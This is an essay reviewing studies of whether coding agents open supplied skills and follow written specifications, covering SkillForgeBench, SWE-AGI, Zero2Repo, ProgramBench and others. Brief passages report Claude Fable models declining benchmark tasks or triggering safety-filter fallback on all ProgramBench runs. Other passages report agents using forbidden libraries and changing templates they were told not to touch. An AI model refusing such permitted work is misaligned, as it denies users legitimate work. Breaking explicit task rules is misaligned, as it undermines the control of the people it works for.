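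The benchmark has four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology, and researchers in those fields supplied the tasks and the skills. In one task, the agent gets an X-ray diffraction pattern and a list of the elements in a sample, and must identify the crystal structure and measure its repeating unit. A program gives half the marks for the measurements and half for how well the crystal model fits the data. It gives zero if the structure is wrong, because a wrong structure can also fit well.

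Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 current models in four harnesses, three times per task and condition, for a total of 1,584 runs. They will then repeat everything with the agent's memory of earlier successes turned on, since an agent that remembers how it solved a task may not need the skill. There are so few tasks that one badly described skill would affect a quarter of the average. The corresponding author's company, BraneMatrix, makes one of the four harnesses.

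### Losses that other studies have measured

SkillBuffBench builds on *SkillsBench* (2026), which compared agents with and without selected skills on 87 tasks. The skills helped in all 18 combinations of model and harness. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 16.6 points, though scores fell on 13 tasks.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the same kind of test progressively harder. When only the picked skills were installed, Claude opened all of them in 49% of runs. With irrelevant skills added, that fell to 31%. In some of the other runs, Claude may have opened one of several skills, but scores dropped as well.

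The 49% is a problem for SkillBuffBench's subtractions because it shows that the agent often doesn't open a skill even when a person has already found it. If the same happens in SkillBuffBench, "picked minus none" will understate the value of the content, and the second subtraction will miss part of the loss. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* adds a condition to deal with this, in which the agent is told to open every picked skill. SkillBuffBench has no such condition, but it records which skills each agent opened.

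Agents fail more often by opening nothing than by opening the wrong skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) installed one relevant skill alone or among 9, 19 or 29 random ones. Most models opened it reliably when it was alone. They opened it much less often when there were ten skills, and adding more changed little. *SkillCoach* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score for selecting skills fell from 98.0 to 78.0 when plausible alternatives were added to the right ones. The model still followed instructions well, so its trouble was mostly in finding the right skills.

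In early 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, found the largest loss from leaving agents to open a skill themselves. Its tests covered features of Next.js 16, which may be newer than a model's training data. According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents with a skill did no better than agents with no documentation. When the prompt told them to use the skill, they passed up to 79% of the tests. The content was evidently useful, so the loss came from agents failing to find and open the skill without that instruction.

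Placing an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md raised the pass rate to 100%. The comparison was uneven because the agent had more information as well as one less decision to make. The index was 8 kilobytes, or very roughly 2,000 tokens, which is far longer than a skill's description. Vercel also has an interest in the subject, because the tests cover its own product and the author works on it. That gives it no obvious reason to prefer either format, but it does make the result narrow. The 100% pass rate fits the earlier finding that documentation helps most with interfaces a model hasn't learned.

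An agent can sometimes skip a skill without giving a worse answer. *mimeo* (2026) turned the public work of well-known computer scientists into skills and tested them on tasks such as code review. The agent opened the installed skill in only 5 of 16 runs, but its answers were about as complete as when the same text was always in the prompt. It never opened the skill based on Richard Sutton's work in the four runs where that skill was installed. This was reasonable, since a description of Sutton's research agenda doesn't look relevant to a code review.

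### SkillForgeBench and requests that never name the skill

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's work meets a skill's requirements. Released in October 2026, it has 842 tasks, each based on a different public skill. The request never names the skill or hints that one exists, but it uses some of the skill's terms without explaining them. An agent should recognise these terms if it has read the skill, but may otherwise interpret them differently.

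One request is for an analysis of the world's nickel supply, including a policy scenario with "hard cut / half success / soft landing layers." The relevant skill explains how to estimate the effect of a government policy on supply. The grader applies ten completion criteria to the finished files and seven process criteria to the trace, such as whether the agent checked afterwards that its calculations included only the intended kind of supply. But the request also states many requirements, including the units and the main sources, so an agent can do much of the task correctly without the skill.

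The results for four of the eight models show both how much agents managed without the skill and how much it added:

| Model | Completion criteria met, without → with skill | All completion criteria met, without → with skill | All process criteria met, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.8% → 85.7% | 21.7% → 40.9% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% → 84.1% | 20.0% → 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.3% → 81.5% | 15.0% → 28.5% | 10.2% |
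| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.3% → 70.0% | 6.8% → 12.6% | 2.4% |

Under strict grading, a skill raised Opus 4.8's score by 19.2 points and Haiku 4.5's by 5.8. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit more from skills, but I wouldn't read much into that gap.

Both models nearly doubled their strict scores, and their gains on individual criteria were almost the same, at 5.9 and 5.7 points. Strict grading alone can turn similar gains on individual criteria into very different gains in strict scores. With eight independent criteria, these gains would add about 13 points to Opus 4.8's strict score and about 3 to Haiku 4.5's.

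The way Li and colleagues wrote the criteria also favours the skill. An agent did each task with and without the skill, another agent drafted criteria from the differences between the two runs, and two experts revised the drafts. These criteria suit a test of whether agents apply a document, but they make the gain weak evidence that skills improve work in general.

The scores also depend on which model grades the work. GPT-5.5, which graded the main results, matched human decisions 96% of the time on a sample of Opus 4.8's work. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same 50 tasks, Opus 4.8's strict completion score with the skill fell from 52% to 30%. The three models in that check kept the same ranking.

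SkillForgeBench compares runs with and without access to a skill, but doesn't separate runs in which the agent opened the skill from runs in which it didn't. A missed requirement could therefore mean that the agent never opened the skill, or that it opened the skill but didn't follow it.

### Being given a file and using it

An agent can also receive prepared guidance in its prompt and not use it. Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Studying Without a Syllabus*. They had AI systems explore collections of documents and tools before any tasks were known, and prepare notes for an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent did better with notes than without them in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered four ways of preparing notes and six benchmarks.

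Some notes were in the prompt, so every run was exposed to them. Another model read the traces and counted a run as using the notes only if the agent fetched their content itself or clearly acted on something distinctive in them. For example, one set of notes for DABStep, a benchmark about payment data, explained that an empty list in a fee rule means the rule applies to everything. The benchmark's own manual doesn't cover that case, so an agent that interpreted empty lists this way counted as using the notes even if it never cited them. An ordinary file search didn't count, because any competent agent might do one.

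The test of use is looser for notes stored in files, because an agent that opened a file counted as having used it even if it visibly ignored the contents. Samuel and colleagues therefore warn against comparing rates of use across methods.

On DABStep, runs in which the agent was observed using the notes scored 0.07 to 0.11 higher (out of 1) than other runs of the same task for three of the four methods. On a benchmark that requires searching about 100,000 documents, runs with observed use scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower for two methods. Agents may turn to notes when they are already struggling, so the notes may not have caused the lower scores.

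Individual cases show the effect of the notes more clearly. In one DABStep task, the notes listed the correct ranges for classifying a merchant's fraud rate. Agents with the notes succeeded in all three attempts. Agents without them failed all ten, and in the one failure examined, the agent had invented its own ranges.

In another task, a forecast of a software company's revenue, the notes pointed to general pricing documents and omitted two images that contained the necessary figures. The agent followed the notes, made up the missing inputs and arrived at $146.2 million instead of $1,438.2 million. This run would have counted as a success under a metric that only tracks which files were opened. Agents got the task right in 6 of 10 attempts without notes and in none of 9 with them.

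### Whether the model, the description or the harness is at fault

An agent may skip a skill because the model misjudges a clear description, because the description is too vague, or because the harness lists it among dozens of others. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the model, the description, or the harness while holding the other two fixed.

Poor descriptions are common. Zhang and colleagues examined 138,133 public skills and found that 67.0% had a fault in the information used to select them. The most common fault was a description with no guidance on when to use the skill. In a test with a simple word-matching search, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was faulty. That gap is modest, and a language model might choose differently from a search program. A more direct test would be to rewrite the description, keep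 the instructions the same and measure whether agents open the skill more often.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a crowded list. As libraries grew, agents opened fewer skills, or none. When the researchers hid only the descriptions of irrelevant skills, agents largely went back to opening the relevant ones. The model and the relevant descriptions hadn't changed, so neither can fully explain the drop. A harness could help by giving the model a shortlist, but it might leave out a skill the agent needs later. Asking agents to plan which skills to use while they could see the full list worked less well.

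The model may still matter, because a better one might cope with the same list. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Kimi opened some or all of the picked skills far more often than Claude, with a loading rate of 86% when only those skills were installed. But as Dong and colleagues point out, most studies run each model in its developer's own harness, which makes the model's effect hard to separate from the harness's. SkillForgeBench avoids this by running all eight models in OpenHands, though it can't show whether another harness would have changed the results.

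SkillBuffBench should be better at showing whether the model or the harness causes a skipped skill, because it runs every model in all four harnesses. If a model skips a skill in one harness but opens it in the other three, the harness is the likely cause, whereas the model is the likely cause if it skips the skill in all four while other models open it.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of skill descriptions because it doesn't vary them. Dong and colleagues also publish only the purpose of each skill and withhold the text, and several of the skills belong to the collaborators who contributed them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a skipped skill had a misleading description, or repeat the experiment with a clearer one.

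Making agents open more skills is not a complete remedy, because they also need to avoid opening irrelevant ones. In *Skill-Use*, the models best at opening relevant skills were not necessarily the best at this.

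## Building software from a written specification

An agent that skips a skill still has the user's request to work from. When the job is to build a whole program from a specification, the document is the request, and an agent that misses a paragraph has to leave something out or guess. The benchmarks for this work start from an empty or nearly empty workspace, so the agent has no existing code to imitate. (A related kind of test also supplies a running copy of the program.)

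### What the agent receives

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild 104 existing Python libraries from written descriptions. Annotators used a program to list every class and function in the original library, then wrote down what each one does, takes as input and returns. The descriptions average about 18,800 tokens and also cover the file layout and required outside packages. The researchers grade each rebuilt library by running the original library's tests on it.

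*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses published standards instead. Its 22 tasks include reading web addresses, unpacking ZIP files and running programs written in Lua. For each, the agent gets the standard, a statement of the task's scope, and a fixed interface that declares the functions the program must provide but leaves them empty. The agent has to write the program in MoonBit, a young language with little public code. It can see 10% of the tests and may submit repeatedly, learning each time whether it has passed the rest.

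*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three designs, uses specifications that language models wrote for 17 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. A requirements document describes each feature's normal behaviour, boundary cases and errors. An interface contract specifies the names, arguments, return values and error types that the tests use. The agent has two hours and sees none of the tests before it submits.

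| | *NL2Repo-Bench* | *SWE-AGI* | *Zero2Repo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 104 | 22 | 17 |
| Language | Python | MoonBit | Six languages |
| Main document | Description of an existing library | Published standard | Requirements and interface contract |
| Tests the agent can see | None | 10% | None |
| Score | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed | Tasks with every test passed |
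| Best result | 40.2% | 19 of 22 | 15 of 17 |

The best results on the three benchmarks aren't comparable, because *NL2Repo-Bench* gives partial credit and the other two use strict grading. Under strict grading, no agent rebuilt more than five of the 104 libraries in *NL2Repo-Bench*.

### From the TOML standard to the hidden tests

In the SWE-AGI task, the agent has to write a parser for TOML, a format for settings files with lines such as `port = 8080`. The parser reads a TOML file and returns its contents as data. The agent starts with the TOML 1.0 standard, the task statement, the empty interface and about 73 of the 733 tests.

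Many of the standard's rules concern input that a parser must reject. Whole numbers can't have leading zeros, for example, so a correct parser rejects `port = 08080`, while a lenient one reads it as 8080. Only a tenth of the tests are visible, so an agent that doesn't read the standard closely may never learn that such a rule matters. Agents can write their own tests from the standard and run them alongside the visible ones. When an agent submits its work, the evaluator runs the hidden tests on a clean copy of the project, and if any fail, the agent can go back to work.

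GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 2,149 lines of code and passed all 733 tests in about 53 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for 13 hours, passed 718 tests and failed the task. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after 39 minutes, having passed 603.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the agents' logged actions by purpose. Of Opus 4.6's 3,093 actions on TOML, 8.6% went to the standard, the task statement or the visible tests, and 18.5% went to sources outside the project. The rules allowed web searches, so some of the information it used about TOML may have come from the web.

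On the hard tasks, agents spent 2–7% of their actions on the specification and visible tests. This is weak evidence that they neglected this material, because one action can load a long passage of the specification into the context window, and 6.6% of Opus 4.6's actions on a hard task is about a hundred actions.

### Scores and unfinished work

The SWE-AGI results date from February 2026, and no newer scores seem to be available:

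| Model | Easy (6 tasks) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) | Total (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Six other models attempted only the easy tasks, and none solved more than two.

Failures ranged from a single missed test to all of them. Opus 4.6 passed 344 of 345 tests for YAML, another settings format. It also wrote 16,991 lines for an interpreter that runs Python programs and passed none of the 653 tests, which looks more like a failure to compile or start than a misreading of the language. On the JavaScript interpreter, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after 45 minutes with 108 of 618 tests passed. GPT-5.2-Codex worked for 42 hours and passed 604, which still counted as a failure.

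*NL2Repo-Bench* tested older models, from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 40.2%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 37.0% and Gemini 3 Pro with 34.2%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 27.6% and GPT-5 21.7%.

Much of the shortfall came from problems with finishing tasks and importing the code, which had little to do with understanding the description. In 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never declared its work finished, often because it stopped to ask whether it should continue and nobody was there to answer. Qwen3-235B in thinking mode often finished too early, declaring itself done within 100 turns in 49.0% of tasks. Many libraries also failed to import, for example because the agent had left out a file that marks a folder as a Python package. An import failure can lose an agent most of its marks even if it understood every function in the description.

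Scores on Zero2Repo are more recent, from a leaderboard that Yang and colleagues consulted on 18 October 2026. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 17:

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not run | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not run | 7 |
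| Qwen3.8 Max | not run | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | not run | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | not run | 5 |

Grok 4.7 solved eight tasks in another harness, Cursor, and four other models solved one to four each. Each agent tried each task once, so the three-task gaps between harnesses could be partly luck. Claude Fable 5.1 is missing because it sometimes declined to continue for safety reasons while Yang and colleagues were building the tasks.

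### Programs that are almost complete

The 18 combinations of model and harness made 306 attempts, of which 134 succeeded. Of the 172 that failed, 51 were never fully graded, mostly because the agent ran out of time or ended its session without submitting. The other 121 were submitted but failed the hidden tests.

Most of those failed attempts were nearly right. Ninety-five passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, 80 at least 95%, and 23 at least 99%. Only three passed less than half. If passing 99% of the tests had counted as success, the success rate would have been 51% instead of 44%. With a threshold of 95%, it would have been 70%.

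With hundreds of tests per task, strict grading leaves almost no room for error. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode failed one task, building a program that detects patterns in prose, because the program failed one of its 388 tests.

Yang and colleagues haven't traced the missed tests to causes. On the YAML task, GPT-6 Astra in one harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in both each passed 505 of 507 tests. These three runs may have failed on the same rule, though the matching scores could be a coincidence. Three other runs passed every test, so it is possible to satisfy them all.

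*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what agents miss. It had agents build or complete 20 projects, mostly in C++, and examined their failures. In a bookstore program, a keyword search had to match the whole keyword, but agents also accepted partial matches, so a search for "math" returned books on "mathematics". In a train-ticket system, every agent built the user accounts and train searches but left out seat management. In a task to build a list, agents assumed that every stored item could start out empty, although the README warned them not to. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may avoid these mistakes.

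Those examples also show why the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how serious a missed requirement is. Zero2Repo's own TOML task requires the parser to let the calling program choose how to read numbers with a decimal point. A payroll program might use this to keep 0.1 as an exact decimal instead of the close approximation computers normally store. An agent that ignored the requirement could still pass most of the task's 302 tests, but its parser would be unsafe for that payroll program.

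### Remembered libraries and standards

The original projects and the standards are public, so an agent could do much of this work from memory. None of the three studies reports a control run without the documents, so the main evidence that agents read them is the design of each benchmark.

*NL2Repo-Bench* has the weakest protection against agents copying the original code. Its tests use the original library's names, so the description has to use them too, and code recalled from training would need no renaming. The tests are public, so a model may have seen them. The agents could use any available tool, including a web browser in the main harness, and might have found the original code online. However, a library needed only ten stars on GitHub (a rough measure of popularity) to qualify, and models probably remember little of the obscure ones. The low scores also suggest that these models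 couldn't reproduce many libraries from any source.

There are few MoonBit programs, so an agent can't simply reproduce a finished MoonBit parser from its training data. But it may know the TOML standard well, along with Python or Rust parsers it could translate, and never open the copy of the standard it was given. Zhang and colleagues also adapted some tests from the standards and their reference materials, which may be in the training data too.

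The parts that Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves provide better evidence that an agent has read the files it was given. In the task on the C language, the parser has to report its results in a format defined for the tests. An agent that passes must have learned that format from the supplied files, though it may have relied on memory for everything about C. Failures are also ambiguous, because an agent can understand a standard and still struggle with MoonBit.

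Yang and colleagues used real programming languages but disguised the projects. Click, a popular Python tool for building command-line programs, became "Optlyn", and the natural-language toolkit NLTK became "Lingora". They also blocked code-hosting sites and stopped agents from installing the originals. An agent that wrote the original names from memory would fail, so any agent that passed must have read the interface contract.

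Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still recognise the project behind the new name. Every requirement describes something the original does. In the TOML task, for example, the parser must raise a general value error, rather than the error it uses for invalid TOML, if the caller's number converter returns a list. Few programmers would guess that rule, but a model that remembered the original parser, tomli, could follow it without reading the specification.

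Yang and colleagues chose well-known projects for the first 11 tasks. Agents succeeded in 51% of their attempts at those tasks and 31% at the other six. Familiarity may explain some of that gap, but the two groups also differ in language and difficulty. Familiarity alone isn't enough for an agent to solve a task, since only two of the 18 combinations solved the Click task and three solved the NLTK task, while 13 solved a task based on a much less famous Zig library. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed one task in each group.

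An agent can't fit its code to hidden tests as it works, but its model may have seen them in training. That risk will grow for Zero2Repo because its tasks and hidden tests are now public.

Two inexpensive experiments would better test whether agents use the documents. Zhang and colleagues could run a no-document control that removes the standards but keeps the task statement and interface. Yang and colleagues could change a few rules, such as which error the TOML parser raises, and update the tests to match. Removing the whole document from Zero2Repo would be less useful, because agents would fail just from not knowing the required function names.

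### Taking detail out of the specification

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested more directly how much agents depend on the specification by removing it in stages. The tasks come from an existing benchmark of Python classes, each of which bundles some data with the functions that work on it. The fullest version gives a description and worked examples for every function. The second drops the examples. The third also shortens the descriptions, leaving out edge cases and how the class stores its data. The barest version keeps only the functions' names and arguments.

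In the main experiment, the agent could always see the constructor, the code that sets up the class's data. That code gives away some of what the descriptions contain, so Chacón Sartori ran a further experiment on 50 classes with the constructor visible or hidden. These are the average shares of tests that Claude Sonnet 4 passed:

| Text supplied | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
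| Descriptions and examples | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| Descriptions only | 77.4% | 63.5% |
| Shortened descriptions | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| Names and arguments only | 56.5% | 44.8% |

The model evidently used the descriptions, because without them its score fell about 36 points when the constructor was hidden. It still passed 44.8% of the tests with almost nothing to read. That result is close to a no-document control, and suggests that an agent can get substantial partial credit on ordinary software by guessing from names. Some of the score may also come from memorization, since the original benchmark is public.

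One class keeps students' grades and has a function called `get_all_students_with_fail_course`. According to the full description, it should return a list of the names of students with any score below 60. An agent without the description correctly guessed the pass mark, but its function returned student numbers and the courses each student had failed. Another function should return a student's average grade, or Python's `None` if there isn't one. The agent's version returned zero for a student with no scores, which was also a reasonable but incorrect guess.

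Those answers come from a part of the study in which two agents each wrote half of a class, one told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries. Together they passed 58.2% of the tests with full descriptions and 24.6% with names alone. When another agent merged two conflicting halves, it passed 88.9% with the full specification and 52.7% without it, and a list of the conflicts didn't help. The exact figures for pairs are somewhat uncertain because the agents may not have received everything they were supposed to. In the published example, both called the class "Unknown" and changed the arguments of some functions.

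The classes are small and Sonnet 4 is an old model, though the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same results for single agents. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies how detailed the specification is for whole projects, with 480 tasks in 12 languages. In the main test, the agent starts from a vague request of about 276 tokens, while the complete requirements average 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user reveals missing requirements when asked about them.

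Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the tests. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements (73.7%, compared with 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8) but passed slightly fewer tests. On 50 smaller projects, four of the six models did best with the complete document. Those four did worse when given the vague request with all the missing answers attached, although the information was essentially the same. An organised document seems easier to build from than a vague request supplemented with answers.

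### When the document leaves something out

An agent can fail a test because the specification is incomplete or unclear. *NL2Repo-Bench* ran agents on draft specifications, and a senior engineer reviewed the failing tests and corrected descriptions that had left out or obscured a detail. Yang and colleagues rewrote the original projects' tests so that they no longer depended on undocumented internals, and checked that the specification covered everything tested. Both teams also confirmed that the original code, or a version adapted from it, passes the tests. This check can't reveal a rule missing from the specification, because the original code implements the rule even if the specification omits it.

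An agent passing with only the document is stronger evidence that the specification is sufficient. At least one agent passed this way on 21 of SWE-AGI's 22 tasks and 16 of Zero2Repo's 17. The exceptions are the JavaScript interpreter and a navigation filter, which estimates position and movement from sensor readings. The best submission for the filter passed 316 of 320 tests. Both tasks may simply be hard, but they are also the ones where a gap in the specification is hardest to rule out.

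Even a pass can hide a gap if the agent remembers the original. Suppose a specification doesn't cover what a program should do with an empty file. An agent that remembers the original will do what the tests expect, while one that has read every line and made a sensible choice may fail. An incomplete specification therefore rewards memory, which is what renamed projects and rare languages are supposed to make useless. (Published research papers, which agents also have to work from, usually leave out far more.)

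Showing agents the tests would fill most gaps in the descriptions. When *NL2Repo-Bench* did this, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and it completely rebuilt 18 libraries instead of 3. But tests also let an agent find its own bugs, so the gain doesn't show that the descriptions were incomplete. Peng and colleagues report a result that suggests running the tests matters a great deal. When they put ready-to-run examples in GLM-5.1's workspace, its score on the smaller projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it could already get the same examples by asking for them.

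Tests can have gaps too. While checking their tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a program had passed one set of tests despite breaking the specification's rule against reading or writing files. They fixed those tests, but a perfect score still covers only the rules that have tests. Lu and colleagues tried to catch violations that tests miss by having scripts and a language model review the code. They found agents using forbidden libraries, leaving out required files and changing templates they had been told not to touch. The model agreed with human reviewers 85% of the time on whether a submission had broken an explicit rule.

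## ProgramBench and rebuilding a program from its manual and its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Meta, gives an agent a finished program and its usage documentation, and the agent has to write new source code for a program that behaves the same way. A user manual leaves out far more than a specification that is meant to be complete, but the agent can also run the program to see what it does.

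The 200 programs range from small command-line tools such as jq, which extracts data from structured text, to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million. The agent chooses the programming language and the design, and has up to six hours and 1,000 steps.

The agent can run the original program any number of times, but it can't inspect it. The file's permissions allow running but not reading, the prompt bans tools that trace the program's inner workings, and the agent has no internet access. The researchers also removed the source code and the project's version history.

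### Working out what to ask the program

An agent that finds a gap in a handbook may have to guess, but in ProgramBench it can check its guess by running the program. Each run shows only what the program does with one input, so the agent has to decide which inputs to try. The manual helps by listing the options, though it may leave out details of how each one works.

If the manual and the program disagree, the agent should copy the program, because the hidden tests are based on what the program does, including its bugs. The manual therefore has less authority than a company handbook.

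One of the programs, cmatrix, fills a terminal with falling characters, and its `-C` option sets their colour. An agent that has read about this option can tell that it must support `-C red`. It should also find out whether `-C RED` works, what happens with a colour that doesn't exist, and what exit code the program returns when it ends. By convention, an exit code of 0 means success and any other number means an error.

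SuanNi, in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 got two of these details wrong:

| Situation | Original cmatrix | Claude Opus 4.7's version |
|---|---|---|
| Colour written in capitals or mixed case | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Colour that doesn't exist | Returns 0 | Returns 1 |
| Graphics library fails to start | Returns 1 | Returns 1 |

When given a nonexistent colour, cmatrix returns exit code 0, as a trial run would show. Opus 4.7's version returned an error code, as a programmer relying on convention would have done. A hidden test can check whether the new program also returns 0. Opus 4.7 failed 19 tests, eight of them because of the exit code.

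GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort read the documentation and then tried more than forty combinations of options over ten rounds, noting the exit codes and error messages. It wrote a version in C, made five small corrections and passed every test. It used 34 model calls, while Opus 4.7 used 178 and still failed. Opus 4.7's trace would show whether it never tried a capitalised colour, or tried one and then wrote the comparison wrongly.

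### How the tests were made

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests. Unlike the agents being evaluated, it could read the original source code. It ran each program with varied inputs and turned the results into checks on the printed output, exit codes or files. It then measured which lines of source code its tests ran, and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

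Some generated tests were too easy, such as those that checked only that the program had exited normally. Yang and colleagues used a program to flag weak checks and had the agent revise them, which cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. They discarded the remaining 3.7%, along with any tests that the original program didn't pass every time. In a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the source code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

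A test writer who can see the source code might check something that an agent with only the manual and the program would never think to try. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks for this and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. Critics dispute this, reporting that the tests for seqtk, a tool for genetic sequences, cover two subcommands that the supplied documentation doesn't mention.

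Even checking every option without error would miss many details. The colour option in cmatrix is documented, but an agent also has to discover how it handles capital letters and invalid input. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent could discover any tested behaviour by running the same command. That makes the tests fair in principle, but the agent still has to think of the command.

Some tests also give inconsistent results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in 34 of the 200 tasks, the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues had already removed tests that the original didn't reliably pass, so the results may depend on the machine or on when the tests are run. An agent could therefore copy a program perfectly and still lose marks. Anthropic excluded the 34 tasks, and in the other 166 it counted only the tests that the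 original passed.

### Scores since May 2026

None of the nine models in the first study fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six models did not reach 95% on any task.

Strict grading is especially demanding when each program has hundreds of tests. The limits on time and steps were rarely a problem, because agents chose to submit in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically ran just 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in one step.

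The first full solution came within a week. Lieret (2026) reported on 12 May, in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, that GPT-5.5 had solved the cmatrix task at both the high and xhigh reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. According to Doroshenko, GPT-5.5 led the 13 models on the leaderboard the next day. It had fully solved 0.5% of tasks (one in 200) and nearly solved 13.5%.

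Later studies mostly report the average share of tests passed, a much more lenient measure. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a harness in which a controller reviews the work so far, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns them to workers. Anthropic instead gave a single agent five sessions, each starting with an empty context window and the code from the previous session.

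| Model | Setup | Average share of tests passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | One session → five sessions | 84% → 93% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5 | One session → five sessions | 83% → 93% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One session → five sessions | 80% → 90% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code → controller with workers | 65.5% → 67.2% | Dahal and colleagues, September |
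| GPT-5.5 | Codex → controller with workers | 58.0% → 71.5% | Dahal and colleagues, September |

The two sources report scores of 80% and 65.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. If the lower score covers all 200 tasks, leaving out the 34 unreliable ones can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.8 would still have averaged 66.4% if it had failed every test in those 34. Anthropic also left out individual tests that the original program failed, and the two teams used different harnesses and budgets. Scores from different developers' releases therefore can't be ranked against each other.

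These averages don't show how many programs an agent rebuilt completely. An agent averaging 93% could have finished many programs or almost none, depending on how its failures are spread across programs. Yang and colleagues consider the share of tests passed meaningful only for comparing models.

ProgramBench scores reported for Claude Fable 5 may largely reflect the work of a different model. When Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, another model can answer instead, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. The prompt calls the task reverse engineering, which may trigger the filters.

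The table also doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so the best agents may well do better now.

### Extra agents help most before coding starts

The gain from several sessions or workers could come from better code or from learning more about the original program. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on this. A lead agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol could hand work to other agents. In some runs, its instructions let it hand over only the exploration and planning, only the coding, or only the checking of the finished version, and it did the rest itself.

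Teams of agents scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Using workers only for exploration and planning gave the same score as using them at every stage and cost half as much. This arrangement raised the score by 3.8 points for each additional $100 spent, compared with at most 2.4 points for any other arrangement.

When the lead used GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, for exploration and planning, the team got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol working alone. Adding explorers kept raising scores, but adding coders or checkers stopped helping beyond four.

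This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding out what the program does. Results on Commit0-Lite offer some support. Its agents also rebuild software, but they receive the tests and an outline of the code, so they have less to discover, and extra agents helped most with writing the code. This evidence is weak because Commit0-Lite has only 16 tasks and its scores are already near the maximum. "Planning" also covers the design of the new program, so the gain on ProgramBench may not come entirely from asking better questions.

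The effect of the controller in the study by Dahal and colleagues is harder to interpret. With GPT-5.5, a simpler controller with the same workers and the same allowance of model calls scored 63.7%, so about 8 of the 13.5 points that the full controller gained over Codex came from its more deliberate control. That control combined planning, memory and choosing what each worker saw, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

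### Whether agents remembered the original code

All 200 programs are open source and many are famous, so a model may have seen their code in training. To test for this, Yang and colleagues made agents use a different programming language from the original. If agents were reproducing code from training, this restriction should have lowered their scores.

Under the restriction, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The restriction also raised the share of runs in which agents used Python from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some models had been choosing languages that suited them badly. The Opus models may have scored lower because they had relied on remembered code, or just because they could no longer use the language they handled best.

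The agents also don't seem to have recited whole programs from memory, because their code differs too much from the originals. Among the agents' programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals, and 60% had three code files or fewer.

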